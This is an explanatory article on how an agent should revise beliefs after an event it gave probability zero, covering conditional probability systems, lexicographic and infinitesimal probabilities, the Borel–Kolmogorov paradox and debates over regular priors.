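# How AI agents should update on events they gave probability zero

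## Why does Bayes' rule fail at probability zero?

Conditioning is the standard way for an agent to revise its probabilities when it learns something. For example, when an agent learns that a die roll was even, its new probability for a six is the probability it previously gave to a six on the supposition that the roll was even. The usual formula divides by the probability the agent had given to what it learned, so it yields no new probabilities if that probability was zero. An event to which an agent's current distribution gives probability zero is a null event for that agent. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians, philosophers and game theorists have studied what an agent should believe after a null event occurs.

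Null events, those with probability zero, matter in several fields. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, points mainly to game theory, where a player has to plan for moves it is certain an opponent will not make. Statisticians encounter null events whenever they treat a measurement as an exact number on a continuous scale. Decision theorists encounter them when an agent that already knows what it will do tries to evaluate its other options.

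### The ratio and Bayes' rule

Modern probability theory rests on the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. It starts from a probability space (Ω, F, P). Ω is the set of possibilities, such as the six faces of a die. F is a collection of subsets of Ω, called events, that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any countable family of them. P assigns each event a nonnegative number, with P(Ω) = 1, and the probability of a union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. In a finite space, the support of P is the set of outcomes with positive probability.

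For events A and B with P(B) > 0, the conditional probability of A given B is the ratio

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For a six given an even number this comes to (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Applying the ratio twice, to a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that both have positive probability, gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis and P(H | E) is the posterior. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) point out in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* that "Bayes' rule" refers both to this formula and to the principle that an agent ought to update by conditioning on what it observes. The formula is undefined when P(E) = 0, so the principle can still apply only if "conditional on E" can be defined in some other way.

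If P(E) = 0, the event "H and E" also has probability zero because it is part of E, so the ratio P(H and E) / P(E) becomes 0/0. Written as a product, the rule is P(H | E) × P(E) = P(H and E), which becomes x × 0 = 0, and every number x satisfies that. The axioms therefore don't contradict themselves at a null event, but they allow any value for P(H | E), which is little help to an agent that needs a specific value to act on.

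A different problem arises when the hypothesis has probability zero but the evidence does not. If P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0, and dividing by a positive P(E) gives P(H | E) = 0. The same argument applies to all later evidence. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to a coin being fair, 0.1 to it having two heads, and 0 to it having two tails. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin and raises the fair coin's probability to 1, where it stays even after a thousand more tails. If the agent had instead given the two-tailed coin a probability of one in a million, twenty tails in a row would have made it more likely than the fair coin.

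The proof requires P(E) > 0, which is easy to miss. After an event with probability zero, the axioms don't determine whether the hypothesis stays at probability zero or rises above it.

Conditioning also creates zeros, because an agent that learns E then gives probability zero to every event incompatible with E. Even if the agent began with a regular prior, one that gives positive probability to every possibility in its space, it loses that property once it conditions, as Hájek (2003) observes in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*.

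### Five kinds of case

Several quite different situations lead to the same 0/0, or to something that resembles it, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The most familiar example of a possible event with probability zero is a continuous quantity taking an exact value, such as a bus arriving after exactly 4 minutes, with no rounding. Each exact waiting time has probability zero, yet one of them occurs every time someone waits for a bus. No choice of distribution can remove all such zeros. At most n mutually exclusive events can each have probability 1/n or more. Applying this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that only countably many can have positive probability. A continuous scale has uncountably many values, so some of them must have probability zero.

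An agent can also give probability zero to one of its own acts. A driver who is certain of taking the bridge, for example, gives probability zero to taking the tunnel. Evidential decision theory values an act by its expected utility conditional on taking it, which means weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. For the tunnel, those weights are all 0/0. Hájek notes that some philosophers deny that agents can assign probabilities to their own free choices at all. On that view, the tunnel has no probability, not even zero. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, suggests instead that the choice is part of the background that any probability presupposes. Neither proposal gives a rule for a driver who does assign the tunnel probability zero.

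An agent can also observe an event that its model excluded because the model was false. For example, an agent might be sure that a coin has two heads and then see it land tails. The agent then learns that it was wrong to give tails probability zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent needs probabilities conditional on events it has ruled out. Hájek imagines an agent that learns a die landed odd and so gives "even" probability zero. He argues that the probability of "even" given "even" is surely still 1, though the ratio is undefined. Easwaran replies that no use of conditional probability requires such a number, because nobody updates on a hypothesis already eliminated, and taking back a belief is a separate process that conditions from a revised state. This reply is convincing if what the agent learned is true. It helps less with the two-headed coin, because the agent there has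 seen a tail and still needs a revised state to condition from.

The fourth kind is an event missing from the agent's space. For example, an agent models a coin toss with Ω = {heads, tails}, and the coin lands on its edge. That event is not in F, so P assigns it no probability, not even zero. Hájek treats propositions that an agent has never considered as gaps of this kind. Bayes' rule fails here before any division takes place, and fixing the problem requires enlarging Ω.

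The last case is a logical contradiction, such as the coin landing heads and not landing heads on the same toss. A contradiction is the empty set, which has probability zero in every probability space. Nobody can observe it, so Bayes' rule doesn't need to give an answer for it. Allowing it as a condition would also create an inconsistency. Any event should have probability 1 given itself, so the empty set would have probability 1 given the empty set, but additivity requires it to have probability 0 under every condition. Halpern's definition of a conditional probability space therefore excludes the empty set as a condition.

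P assigns probability zero to the contradiction, the excluded tail, the rejected tunnel and the bus at exactly 4 minutes, so P alone cannot distinguish them. Pruss (2011) gives an example of two random numbers that have exactly the same unconditional probabilities, although the second cannot equal 1/2. Given that the result is either 1/2 or 3/4, the first intuitively has an even chance of being 1/2 and the second has no chance. If the intuition is sound, no procedure that takes only P as its input can give the right answer for both.

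### Conditioning on a variable

For continuous measurements, Kolmogorov's solution was to define the probabilities conditional on each possible reading of an instrument all together, rather than treating one null event in isolation. The possible readings form a partition, a set of events of which exactly one must occur, and an agent that reads the instrument learns which one did. The conditional probabilities, taken together, must agree with P.

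Yan and colleagues give an example with a waiting time Y. The unknown rate θ at which buses arrive has prior density 4θe^(−2θ), whose mean is 1. Given θ, the waiting time has density θe^(−θy). Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the result integrates to 1 over θ gives the posterior density

p(θ | y) = ((y + 2)³ / 2) × θ² e^(−(2+y)θ).

The posterior mean of the rate is 3/(2 + y), so a wait of 4 minutes lowers the expected rate from 1 to 1/2. The ratio formula would divide by the probability that Y = y, which is zero, but this calculation divides by the density of Y at y, which is positive. If the densities are continuous, ordinary conditioning on the positive-probability event that Y lies within a small distance of y gives a distribution that converges to the same result as the distance shrinks to zero.

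The general notion is a regular conditional probability. Let G be the collection of events whose truth or falsity the observation reveals. A regular conditional probability given G assigns to each event B and each outcome ω a number P(B | G)(ω), under three conditions:

1. For a fixed ω, the numbers for all the events B form a probability distribution.
2. For a fixed B, the number depends on ω only through what the observation reveals.
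3. For every event A in G, the integral of P(B | G)(ω) over A, weighted by P, equals P(A and B).

Condition 3 replaces the ratio P(A and B)/P(A). If A is a single member of the partition, the conditional probability of B has a constant value c throughout A, and condition 3 becomes c × P(A) = P(A and B). When P(A) is positive, c equals the ratio. When P(A) is zero, both sides are zero, so any value of c satisfies the condition.

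So the theory determines the conditional distributions only up to a set of readings with total probability zero. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with the bus example by replacing the posterior with the density e^(−θ) only at y = 42. The expected rate after a wait of 42 is then 1, instead of the 3/44 (about 0.07) that the formula above gives. Both versions satisfy the definition. They argue that this does no harm in practice, because two statisticians who hold the two versions have zero probability of observing a waiting time of exactly 42, and the ordinary calculation yields the sensible version anyway.

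### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, a problem that Joseph Bertrand raised in 1889, shows that the choice of partition can change the answer.

Pick a point uniformly from the surface of a sphere, so that the probability of a region is proportional to its area. Describe the point by its latitude φ, from −π/2 at the south pole to π/2 at the north pole, and its longitude λ, from −π to π. Circles of latitude get shorter towards the poles in proportion to cos φ, so the joint density of the two coordinates is

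p(φ, λ) = cos φ / 4π.

Integrating over longitude gives latitude the density (1/2)cos φ. Integrating over latitude gives longitude the constant density 1/2π.

Now condition on the equator by way of latitude. At φ = 0 the joint density is 1/4π and the density of latitude is 1/2. Dividing gives

p(λ | φ = 0) = (1/4π) / (1/2) = 1/2π,

a uniform distribution around the circle. Then condition on a meridian by way of longitude:

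p(φ | λ = 0) = (cos φ / 4π) / (1/2π) = (1/2)cos φ.

This distribution is concentrated near the equator. The line λ = 0 is half a great circle, running from pole to pole. The opposite meridian, λ = π, completes the circle, and by symmetry each half then has density (1/4)cos φ.

A great circle through the poles has the same shape and size as the equator, and nothing physical marks the poles of a plain sphere. If the poles are a quarter-turn away from a great circle C, then C is the equator and the distribution on it is uniform. If the poles are on C, then C is a pair of meridians and the density on it is proportional to the cosine of latitude. The two calculations disagree even though they use the same set of points and the same distribution over the sphere. For example, given that the point lies on a chosen meridian, the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2 by the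 cosine density and 1/3 by arc length.

Easwaran shows that the uniform answer is wrong for an agent about to learn the point's longitude, so the cosine can't be dismissed as an artefact of coordinates. Half of the sphere's area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the unconditional probability of that belt is 1/2. The agent's conditional probabilities for the belt should therefore average 1/2 over all the meridians. The uniform answer makes each of them 1/3, so the agent would know beforehand that its probability would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever longitude it learned. Symmetry does not favour the uniform answer here, because although the sphere looks the same after any rotation, its division into meridians stays the same only under rotations that keep the poles in place or swap them.

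The discrepancy arises because the neighbouring events have different shapes. Approaching the equator by latitude means conditioning on a thin band of latitudes and letting it shrink. This band has the same width all the way round. Approaching a meridian by longitude means conditioning on a thin wedge between two meridians and letting it narrow. The wedge is widest at the equator and tapers to a point at each pole, so more of the probability lies near the equator, however narrow the wedge becomes.

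The same problem arises without spheres. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) opens with an algebraic example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and suppose an agent learns that they are equal. The agent's updated density for X₁ depends on how this event is described. If the agent learns that "the difference is 0", the density becomes e^(−x²)/√π, which is highest at x = 0. If it learns that "the ratio is 1", the density becomes |x|e^(−x²), which is zero at x = 0.

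Kolmogorov concluded that one cannot condition on a null event without specifying a partition. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of Kolmogorov's book, Borel had asked for something more concrete, a realistic description of the measurement that divides the possibilities into events of positive probability. On either account, a distribution P and a null event are not enough to determine a conditional distribution. In *The lion in the attic*, Bungert and Wacker (2020) claim that almost any probability measure can serve as the conditional one on a null set.

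Later proposals differ over what to add. Bungert and Wacker use a geometric measure of the size of the null set. Trésor and Lukashchuk add a metric, which is a rule for the distance between possibilities. They define the conditional distribution as a limit of distributions that concentrate ever closer to the null set while departing as little as possible from the prior. On the sphere, distance along the surface gives a uniform distribution on every great circle, while distance on a flat map gives a cosine distribution on the meridians. Trésor and Lukashchuk also simulated two instruments measuring an object's orientation and checked how often nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true angle. The intervals had the right coverage when the metric in the analysis matched the geometry of the instrument that supplied the null event. The other metric gave miscalibrated intervals, and the two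 analyses diverged further as the sensor noise grew. Neither metric was right in both set-ups, which is consistent with Borel's demand.

Critics of Kolmogorov's approach object that an agent sometimes learns just the event. A statistician who hears only that two quantities are equal has no partition to condition on. Easwaran answers that in an experiment the set-up supplies a partition, and that ignoring it causes errors even where nothing has probability zero. In a well-known puzzle, two of three prisoners will die, and prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will. The guard names prisoner 1, and prisoner 3 concludes that his own chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. He has conditioned on "prisoner 1 will die", but he learned "the guard named prisoner 1". If the guard chooses between the other two with equal probability when both will die, prisoner 3's chance is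 still 1/3. Easwaran's answer is persuasive for planned measurements but weaker for news the agent did not seek, where it may have no settled view of what else it could have learned.

### Why this does not help with a single surprise

The agent that is sure its coin has two heads can partition the outcomes into heads and tails. Condition 3 fully determines the conditional distribution given heads, but places no constraint on the distribution given tails, because tails has probability zero. Yan and colleagues make the general point with an indicator variable, which equals 1 if an event A occurs and 0 if it does not. When A is null, every version of the conditional distribution agrees at the value 0, and the distribution at the value 1 is arbitrary. Rewriting an event as a variable therefore adds no information about it. The driver who is certain of taking the bridge has the same problem, since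 bridge and tunnel form a partition but the tunnel still has probability zero.

Conditioning on an event of probability zero can still work for continuous measurements, because each reading has others close to it. Waits of nearly 4 minutes together have positive probability, and if the conditional distributions vary smoothly, they determine the distribution given a wait of exactly 4 minutes. A tail from a supposedly two-headed coin has no such nearby outcomes. Hájek makes the same point about the die that landed odd, noting that taking limits may solve the equator case but doesn't help in finite cases.

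The reassurance from the altered bus example also fails here. Two statisticians could disagree about a wait of 42 without worrying, because their own model gave probability zero to ever observing it. An agent whose model gives probability zero to tails could use the same calculation to justify ignoring that case, but if the coin lands tails, the calculation depends on a distribution that the result has just refuted. To have any definite belief at that point, the agent needs something that P does not contain, such as conditional probabilities specified from the outset or a second distribution held in reserve.

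## Which formal systems define beliefs after a probability-zero event?

An ordinary probability distribution doesn't determine what an agent should believe after a probability-zero event. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have developed four main ways to add the missing information. An agent can take conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from unconditional ones, keep a ranked list of distributions, use infinitely small but nonzero probabilities, or treat its distribution as the limit of distributions that give every possibility a positive probability.

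One example, simplified from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, illustrates all four systems. An agent tosses a coin that can land heads, tails, or on its edge, or get lost. The agent gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, so "edge" and "lost" are null events. It then learns that the coin showed neither face, and wants to give "edge" probability 3/4 and "lost" 1/4.

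### Conditional probability as the basic notion

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper and the statistician Bruno de Finetti each proposed treating conditional probability as basic and deriving unconditional probability from it. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi supplied most of the modern axioms in the 1950s. In 1986, Roger Myerson brought the idea into game theory, where it is usually called a conditional probability system.

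Such a system has a space W of possibilities, a collection F of events, and a collection F′ of events that can serve as conditions. The empty set is never a condition. The system gives a number P(V | U) between 0 and 1 to each event V and each condition U. Halpern states three axioms:

1. P(U | U) = 1.
2. If V₁ and V₂ are mutually exclusive, then P(V₁ or V₂ | U) = P(V₁ | U) + P(V₂ | U).
3. If V lies inside X and X lies inside U, and both X and U are conditions, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

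The first two rules make P(· | U) a probability distribution concentrated on U. The third, the chain rule, connects the distributions for different conditions. If P(X | U) is positive, dividing the chain rule by it gives the ratio formula. If P(X | U) is zero, the chain rule does not determine P(V | X), so the system has to specify it separately.

The agent's unconditional probabilities are its probabilities conditional on W. For the coin, P(heads | W) = P(tails | W) = 1/2, and the system also contains P(edge | neither face) = 3/4 and P(lost | neither face) = 1/4. The chain rule determines other values from these. For instance, P(edge | heads or edge) must be 0, because P(edge | W) is 0 while P(heads or edge | W) is 1/2.

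The chain rule also constrains beliefs inside a null event. Suppose a lost coin is either down a drain or under a cupboard, and the agent considers these equally likely given "lost". Since P(lost | neither face) is 1/4, P(drain | neither face) must be 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. If the agent put it at 1/5 instead, its belief about the drain would depend on how it learned that the coin was lost. Hearing "lost" straight away would give the drain probability 1/2, but hearing "neither face" first and then "lost" would give (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5.

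A conditional probability system is a Popper space if its conditions satisfy three further requirements. Every condition must be an event in F. Any event in F that contains a condition must also be a condition. If P(V | U) is positive, then "U and V" must be a condition, since an agent that considers V possible after learning U should then be able to learn V.

Without these requirements, an agent's conditional probabilities can form an inconsistent cycle. Halpern gives an example with four possibilities, where the agent can condition only on pairs of them. Given the relevant pairs, w₃ is twice as likely as w₁, w₁ is as likely as w₂, w₂ is twice as likely as w₄, and w₄ is as likely as w₃. Multiplying these ratios makes w₃ four times as likely as itself. The chain rule does not exclude this, because no pair contains another. In a Popper space, the agent could also condition on W, the set of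 all four possibilities, and no probabilities given W could agree with all four comparisons. Game theorists sometimes allow conditioning only on what a player could observe, which need not give a Popper space. Halpern shows that such cycles still can't arise if players never forget anything, because any two observations are then either nested or incompatible.

Popper's own axioms apply to sentences and allow conditioning on a contradiction. Every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction, and additivity applies only when the condition is not a contradiction (Brickhill and Horsten, 2018, *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*).

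### A ranked list of distributions

The second approach keeps several ordinary probability distributions in order of priority. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) defines a lexicographic probability system as a finite list of distributions over the same possibilities. For the coin, P₀ gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and P₁ gives "edge" probability 3/4 and "lost" probability 1/4.

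To condition on an event E, the agent deletes every distribution that gives E probability zero. It conditions the others on E by the ratio formula and keeps them in the same order. The first remaining distribution gives the agent's new beliefs. When the agent learns that the coin landed on neither face, it deletes P₀ and adopts P₁. If it learns only that the coin did not land heads, P₀ now gives tails probability one, and P₁ stays second on the list, unchanged. If every distribution on the list gives E probability zero, the agent's beliefs are still undefined.

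The list also affects choices, because the agent compares two options by their expected utility under P₀ and uses P₁ only to break a tie. Blume and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent never picks an option that is worse in some possibility and better in none. Ordinary expected utility permits such a choice when the option is worse only in a null event. For example, if a free ticket pays $10 if the coin lands on its edge, an ordinary agent with P₀ is indifferent about taking it, while an agent with the list (P₀, P₁) takes it.

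A tie-breaker of this kind never outweighs any difference at a higher rank, however small. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die. The first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die shows face 1. The other pays one dollar if it shows face 2 or lands on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second otherwise, so no value of v makes it indifferent. The eight corners have probability zero in both distributions, so the agent ignores them unless it adds a third distribution that includes them.

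The distributions on a list may also overlap, and an overlapping list can express preferences that no conditional probability system can. In Halpern's example with two states, w₁ and w₂, P₀ gives each state probability 1/2, and P₁ gives w₁ probability 1. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 in w₁ to a bet that pays 1 in w₂, but prefers the bet on w₂ if it pays any more than 1. A conditional probability system can't produce both preferences because it gives w₁ a single real probability. If that probability is 1/2, the agent is indifferent between the equal bets. If it is higher, say 0.51, the agent still prefers the bet on w₁ when the other bet pays 1.01.

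### Infinitesimals and limits

A third solution is to replace the zeros with infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hammond's *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (1992) uses the smallest number system that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, ε. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε, such as (1 + 3ε)/(2 − ε²). A ratio counts as positive if it is positive when ε is replaced by any sufficiently small positive real number. For every positive whole number n, 1 − nε is therefore positive, so ε is smaller than 1/n.

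The agent can now give heads and tails (1 − ε)/2 each, "edge" 3ε/4 and "lost" ε/4. These add up to 1, and "neither face" has probability ε. The ratio formula works without any change:

P(edge | neither face) = (3ε/4) / ε = 3/4.

When a conditional probability is a real number plus or minus an infinitesimal, rounding it to the nearest real number gives the value in the matching conditional probability system. For example, the probability of "edge" given "heads or edge" is infinitesimal, so it rounds to 0.

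The fourth approach uses only real numbers. For each integer n ≥ 2, let Pₙ give heads and tails (1 − 1/n)/2 each, "edge" 3/(4n) and "lost" 1/(4n). Each Pₙ has full support, meaning that it gives every possibility positive probability. As n grows, the probability of "neither face" is 1/n and shrinks to zero, but the conditional probability of "edge" given "neither face" is 3/4 for every n. The agent takes the limit, 3/4, as its conditional belief. Game theorists construct such sequences from trembles, which are small positive probabilities that they give to every action and then shrink towards zero. The standard example is sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982.

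Many sequences of distributions have the same limit but lead to different beliefs. If "edge" has probability 1/n and "lost" has probability 1/n², the probability of "edge" given that one of the two happened is n/(n + 1), which tends to 1. If the conditional probabilities instead alternate between 3/4 and 1/4, they don't converge. On a finite space, nonconvergence is a minor problem because Hammond shows that the conditional probability systems form a compact set, so some subsequence always gives a limit for every condition at once. Hammond also reports that Myerson originally defined these systems through such limits.

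### When the systems are equivalent

Halpern proves that, on a finite space, Popper spaces correspond one-to-one with lexicographic systems whose distributions have disjoint supports. The proof builds the list of distributions starting with P₀, the distribution given W. It then removes the support of P₀ from W and, if the remainder can serve as a condition, takes P₁ to be the distribution given that remainder. It repeats this step until what remains can no longer serve as a condition. For the coin, this recovers P₀ and P₁ in two steps. Dominiak and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call ordered surprises.

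To compare lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities, Halpern calls two systems equivalent if they rank all real-valued bets in the same order by expected value. On a finite space, every lexicographic system is equivalent to an infinitesimal one, and vice versa. For example, the list (P₀, P₁, P₂) becomes (1 − ε − ε²)P₀ + εP₁ + ε²P₂, which ranks bets the same way for any positive infinitesimal ε.

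Infinite spaces complicate both comparisons. Halpern's results depend on whether probabilities are countably additive, as Kolmogorov's axioms require, or only finitely additive.

| Space | Popper spaces and lexicographic systems | Lexicographic and infinitesimal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | One-to-one, if the lists have disjoint supports | Equivalent |
| Infinite, countably additive | One-to-one, for lists in which earlier distributions give the later ones' supports probability zero | Infinitesimal systems are more general |
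| Infinite, finitely additive | Some Popper spaces match no list | Infinitesimal systems are more general |

The one-to-one result for countably additive systems is due to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, and it allows infinitely long lists.

Without countable additivity, a Popper space may have no matching list of probability distributions. Halpern credits Robert Stalnaker with an example, a fair lottery over the natural numbers. The events are the finite sets of numbers and the sets that leave out only finitely many. Given a finite set, each of its members is equally likely. Given one of the larger sets, every finite set has probability zero. These conditional probabilities form a Popper space. A matching list would need a distribution that gives every number the same positive probability, but enough of those probabilities would add up to more than 1. The lottery is easy to describe with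 infinitesimals, because each number has the same infinitesimal probability ε.

In another of Halpern's examples, each number is infinitely more likely than all smaller ones. The distribution for 5 would have to come before the one for 4, the one for 6 before that, and so on without end, so the list would have no first distribution.

Countable additivity excludes both examples, since each gives every single number probability zero and all of them together probability 1. But even with countable additivity, lexicographic systems aren't as general as infinitesimal ones. Halpern gives a countably additive distribution with probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2 and so on, and proves that no list ranks bets the same way. The infinitesimal parts of these probabilities shrink more slowly than the real parts.

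The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that Popper's approach and the infinitesimal one agree once conditional probabilities are rounded to real numbers, and concluded that they "amount to the same thing". Halpern objects that rounding removes differences that affect choice. If ε is a positive infinitesimal, an agent that gives two states probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε prefers to bet on the first, while an agent that gives them 1/2 each is indifferent. Rounding gives both agents the same conditional probabilities. McGee's conclusion is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what an agent believes after a surprise, but Halpern's objection matters when the agent has to choose between options that are otherwise tied.

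Brickhill and Horsten defend a broader equivalence. They extend McGee's theorem to a class of infinitesimal probabilities with better rules for infinite sums. They also give these probabilities a lexicographic form by dropping the requirement that every set of ranks has a first member. Halpern's second lottery depends on that requirement.

### What the agent still has to supply

All four versions of the coin example give 3/4 because the agent supplied that number. The axioms would also allow 1/10 for "edge" and 9/10 for "lost". Hammond notes a trivial exception, where the agent has no choice to make. If only one possibility in a finite space has probability zero, it must have probability 1 given that it occurs.

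The same is true of the agent that is sure its coin has two heads and then sees a tail. Suppose its second distribution gives a fair coin 0.9 and a two-tailed coin 0.1. Under that distribution a tail has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so after the tail the fair coin has probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. An agent with the two figures swapped would give the fair coin 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. Both agents are coherent, and none of the four formalisms favours one over the other.

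Specifying these beliefs in advance lets the agent plan for the surprise and reach the same beliefs whether it learns a fact all at once or in stages. After the surprise, the agent returns to ordinary conditioning. In the first version, for example, a second tail lowers the probability that the coin is fair from 0.82 to about 0.69.

An agent with a fallback hypothesis can still switch to it too late, or never. Suppose the agent's first distribution describes a fair coin and its second a two-tailed coin. No finite run of tails makes the agent discard the first distribution, because a fair coin could produce any such run. Infinitesimal probabilities give the same result. If the two-tailed coin starts with infinitesimal probability ε, n tails multiply its odds by 2ⁿ, but the odds remain infinitesimal for any finite n.

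### Independent moves in games

Hammond argues that games require infinitesimals because theorists usually want players' moves to be independent. In a two-player example, each player's own conditional probability system gives the planned move probability 1 and a deviation probability 0. An observer then learns that exactly one player deviated. Multiplying the probabilities, as one would if they were all positive, doesn't help the observer work out which player it was, because "only player 1 deviated" (0 × 1) and "only player 2 deviated" (1 × 0) both get probability 0. Hammond shows that the probability that it was player 1 can be anything from 0 to 1 and still be consistent with both players' systems and with the condition that learning one player's move gives no information about the other's.

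Infinitesimal probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose player 1 deviates with probability 3ε and player 2 independently deviates with probability ε, where ε is infinitesimal. Then the probability that only player 1 deviates is 3ε(1 − ε), and the probability that only player 2 does is ε(1 − 3ε). Given that exactly one deviated, the probability that it was player 1 is infinitesimally close to 3/4. If player 1's probability of deviating is ε² instead, it was almost certainly player 2. Hammond concludes that probabilities in games must come from a number system that allows multiplication and division, and that neither conditional probability systems nor ranked lists are rich enough.

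Hammond's argument is sound for those two, though the extra precision again comes from an input. Writing 3ε and ε specifies the relative likelihood of the two deviations, which the players' separate conditional systems leave out. Sequences of full-support distributions can specify it too. If the players deviate with probabilities 3/n and 1/n, ordinary multiplication also gives 3/4 in the limit. Halpern proves a general result of this kind about a strong form of independence, which Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny had defined using sequences of ordinary distributions. A Popper space satisfies it exactly when some infinitesimal distribution with the same rounded conditional probabilities makes the variables independent. So Hammond's argument gives no reason to prefer infinitesimals to sequences.

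Exact independence also depends on details that may not matter to the agent. In another of Halpern's examples, two events each have infinitesimal probability ε. They are independent if they occur together with probability ε², but not if that probability is ε³, even though the two distributions rank all bets the same way. Halpern therefore proposes a weaker condition, approximate independence, under which learning that one event occurred may change the probability of the other only by an infinitesimal.

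### Limits and uniqueness

Critics object that infinitesimals break ordinary limits. Among the real numbers, the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on has 1 as its least upper bound. In Hammond's number system, 1 − ε and 1 − 3ε are also larger than every term, and the sequence has no least upper bound. The usual definition of an infinite sum relies on such bounds, so countable additivity needs a new definition.

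Halpern restores the limit by letting the coefficient of each power of ε converge separately, but this makes choices discontinuous. Suppose one event has probability 1/3 − ε. In a separate series, each event contains the one before, and their probabilities are 1/6, 1/4, 7/24 and so on, approaching 1/3. The agent would rather bet on the first event than on any event in the series, but would rather bet on the union of the series, which has probability 1/3, than on the first event. Lexicographic systems have the same problem. Proofs that games have equilibria rely on continuity, although Halpern knows of none that uses it in quite this form.

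Brickhill and Horsten use a different kind of limit. They calculate an event's probability within finite samples of the space, then combine the results using an ultrafilter, a rule that settles which collections of samples count as "almost all" of them. This gives a sum rule that works for infinite families of any size, but the probabilities depend on which of many possible ultrafilters is used. For example, in a fair lottery over 1, 2, 3 and so on, the share of even numbers in the sample {1, …, n} is exactly 1/2 when n is even and slightly less when n is odd. The probability of drawing an even number is therefore 1/2 under one ultrafilter and infinitesimally smaller under another.

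The objection about uniqueness is weak on a finite space, because Hammond's number system needs no ultrafilter and, by Halpern's theorem, the choice of infinitesimal doesn't affect how the agent ranks bets. But even a finite game has an infinite space of possibilities if they include everything each player might believe about the others. An agent that needs ordinary limits on an infinite space can use a countably additive Popper space, which has only real-valued probabilities. It then can't break ties lexicographically, or work out from the players' separate systems which player was more likely to have deviated.

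## Can an agent avoid giving probability zero to the truth?

An agent could try to avoid null events by choosing a prior that rules nothing out. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving probability 0 only to logically false statements and probability 1 only to logically true ones. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". A prior that follows the rule is called regular.

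The main argument for regularity is that a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, whatever positive-probability evidence comes in. Another argument is that an agent that gives probability zero to a coin landing on its edge would think it fair to give away a ticket that pays $10 if that happens, even though it could lose $10 and could never gain anything. A regular agent never regards such a deal as fair, which is why some authors call regularity "strict coherence". Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, count Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony among the early advocates of regularity.

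### Regularity on a continuum

Regular priors are easy to find on a finite space, and on a countably infinite one the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give one. On a continuum, real-valued probabilities must be zero for all but countably many exact points, because only countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive probability. Giving up countable additivity doesn't remove this limit, because the proof adds up only finitely many probabilities at a time.

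Statisticians usually settle for giving every interval positive probability. Philosophers who want every point to have positive probability turn to infinitesimals.

In *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, Williamson (2007) argued that infinitesimals can't preserve regularity either. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first does. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2. But both events are endless runs of heads from a fair coin, so it seems that x = y. If so, x = x/2, which means x must be 0. Allowing x to be infinitesimal doesn't change this, because infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic as real numbers.

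Williamson supports the step x = y with a second coin, whose tosses begin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. The second coin landing heads on every toss differs from the first coin doing so only in starting time. It also takes place at the same moments as the first coin landing heads on every toss after its first. It is hard to see why any of these three events should be more likely than the others.

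Most replies deny that x = y. Ruth Weintraub objects that the argument relabels the tosses, treating the second as if it were the first, and that infinitesimal probabilities don't allow this. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) endorses her reply. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) describes a model in which the number of tosses is N, an infinite whole number in an extended number system. All N tosses land heads with probability 2^(−N), and all but the first do so with probability 2^(−(N−1)), which is twice as large. The second run is one toss shorter, so the events are not of the same kind. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) accepts as a general rule that starting one flip later doubles the probability of all heads. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, maintains that earlier work had refuted the argument before Williamson published it.

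Bottazzi and Katz add that Williamson's conclusion depends on labelling the tosses with the ordinary whole numbers, which form the same kind of sequence when the first is removed. They regard this as a choice of mathematical model that no physical fact requires. But they concede that tosses "infinitely many times at one second intervals" can't be a sequence of N tosses in their sense, so their model changes Williamson's example. The replies do show that infinitesimal regularity is consistent, but it allows two processes that differ only in when they start to have different probabilities. Pruss prefers real-valued probabilities because they preserve such symmetries more easily.

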